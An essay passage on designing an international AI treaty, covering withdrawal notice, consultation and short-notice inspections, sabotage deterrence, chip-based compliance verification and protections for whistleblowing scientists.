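How much notice a country should give before leaving an AI treaty depends on what the other members can do in that time. Twelve months would be ample if they could rebuild their own programmes by then, but far too little if the departing country had already trained a banned model in secret. The treaty could let every member keep enough chips and staff to resume work quickly, so that nobody gains much by leaving first, but the race would then restart at nearly full speed if the treaty broke down.

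A duty to consult before leaving an AI treaty would place little burden on its members. The INF Treaty's commission met rarely and was no help once the dispute was serious, so an AI treaty should require regular meetings and let any member call an urgent one within days. It could also allow short-notice inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed them since 1997, with as little as 12 hours' warning, but no member requested one in its first 25 years. Governments seem to have feared the diplomatic damage from an accusation that might prove wrong. Routine inspections avoid this problem because they require no accusation.

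Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely less on a treaty. They think the threat of sabotage would deter any state from racing for dominance, and they want governments to tell one another in advance which projects would provoke it. Their plan requires good information about what rivals are training. A government that knew little might attack a harmless data centre or miss a dangerous one, and a rival could respond to the threat by hiding its work better.

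*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, lists six ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to them. Baker and colleagues think these methods could eventually work together, so that a state would have to defeat several at once to cheat, but engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices. Chip monitoring also becomes less useful as researchers learn to train strong models with less computing power, a problem that Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Governments would also hesitate to let foreign equipment near their military data centres, where they would most need to check each other.

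The other three methods depend on people, including protected whistleblowers. Vladimir Pasechnik had to defect to expose the Soviet germ programme. A treaty could give scientists the right to speak to inspectors without leaving their country, though a government planning to cheat would watch those scientists closely.
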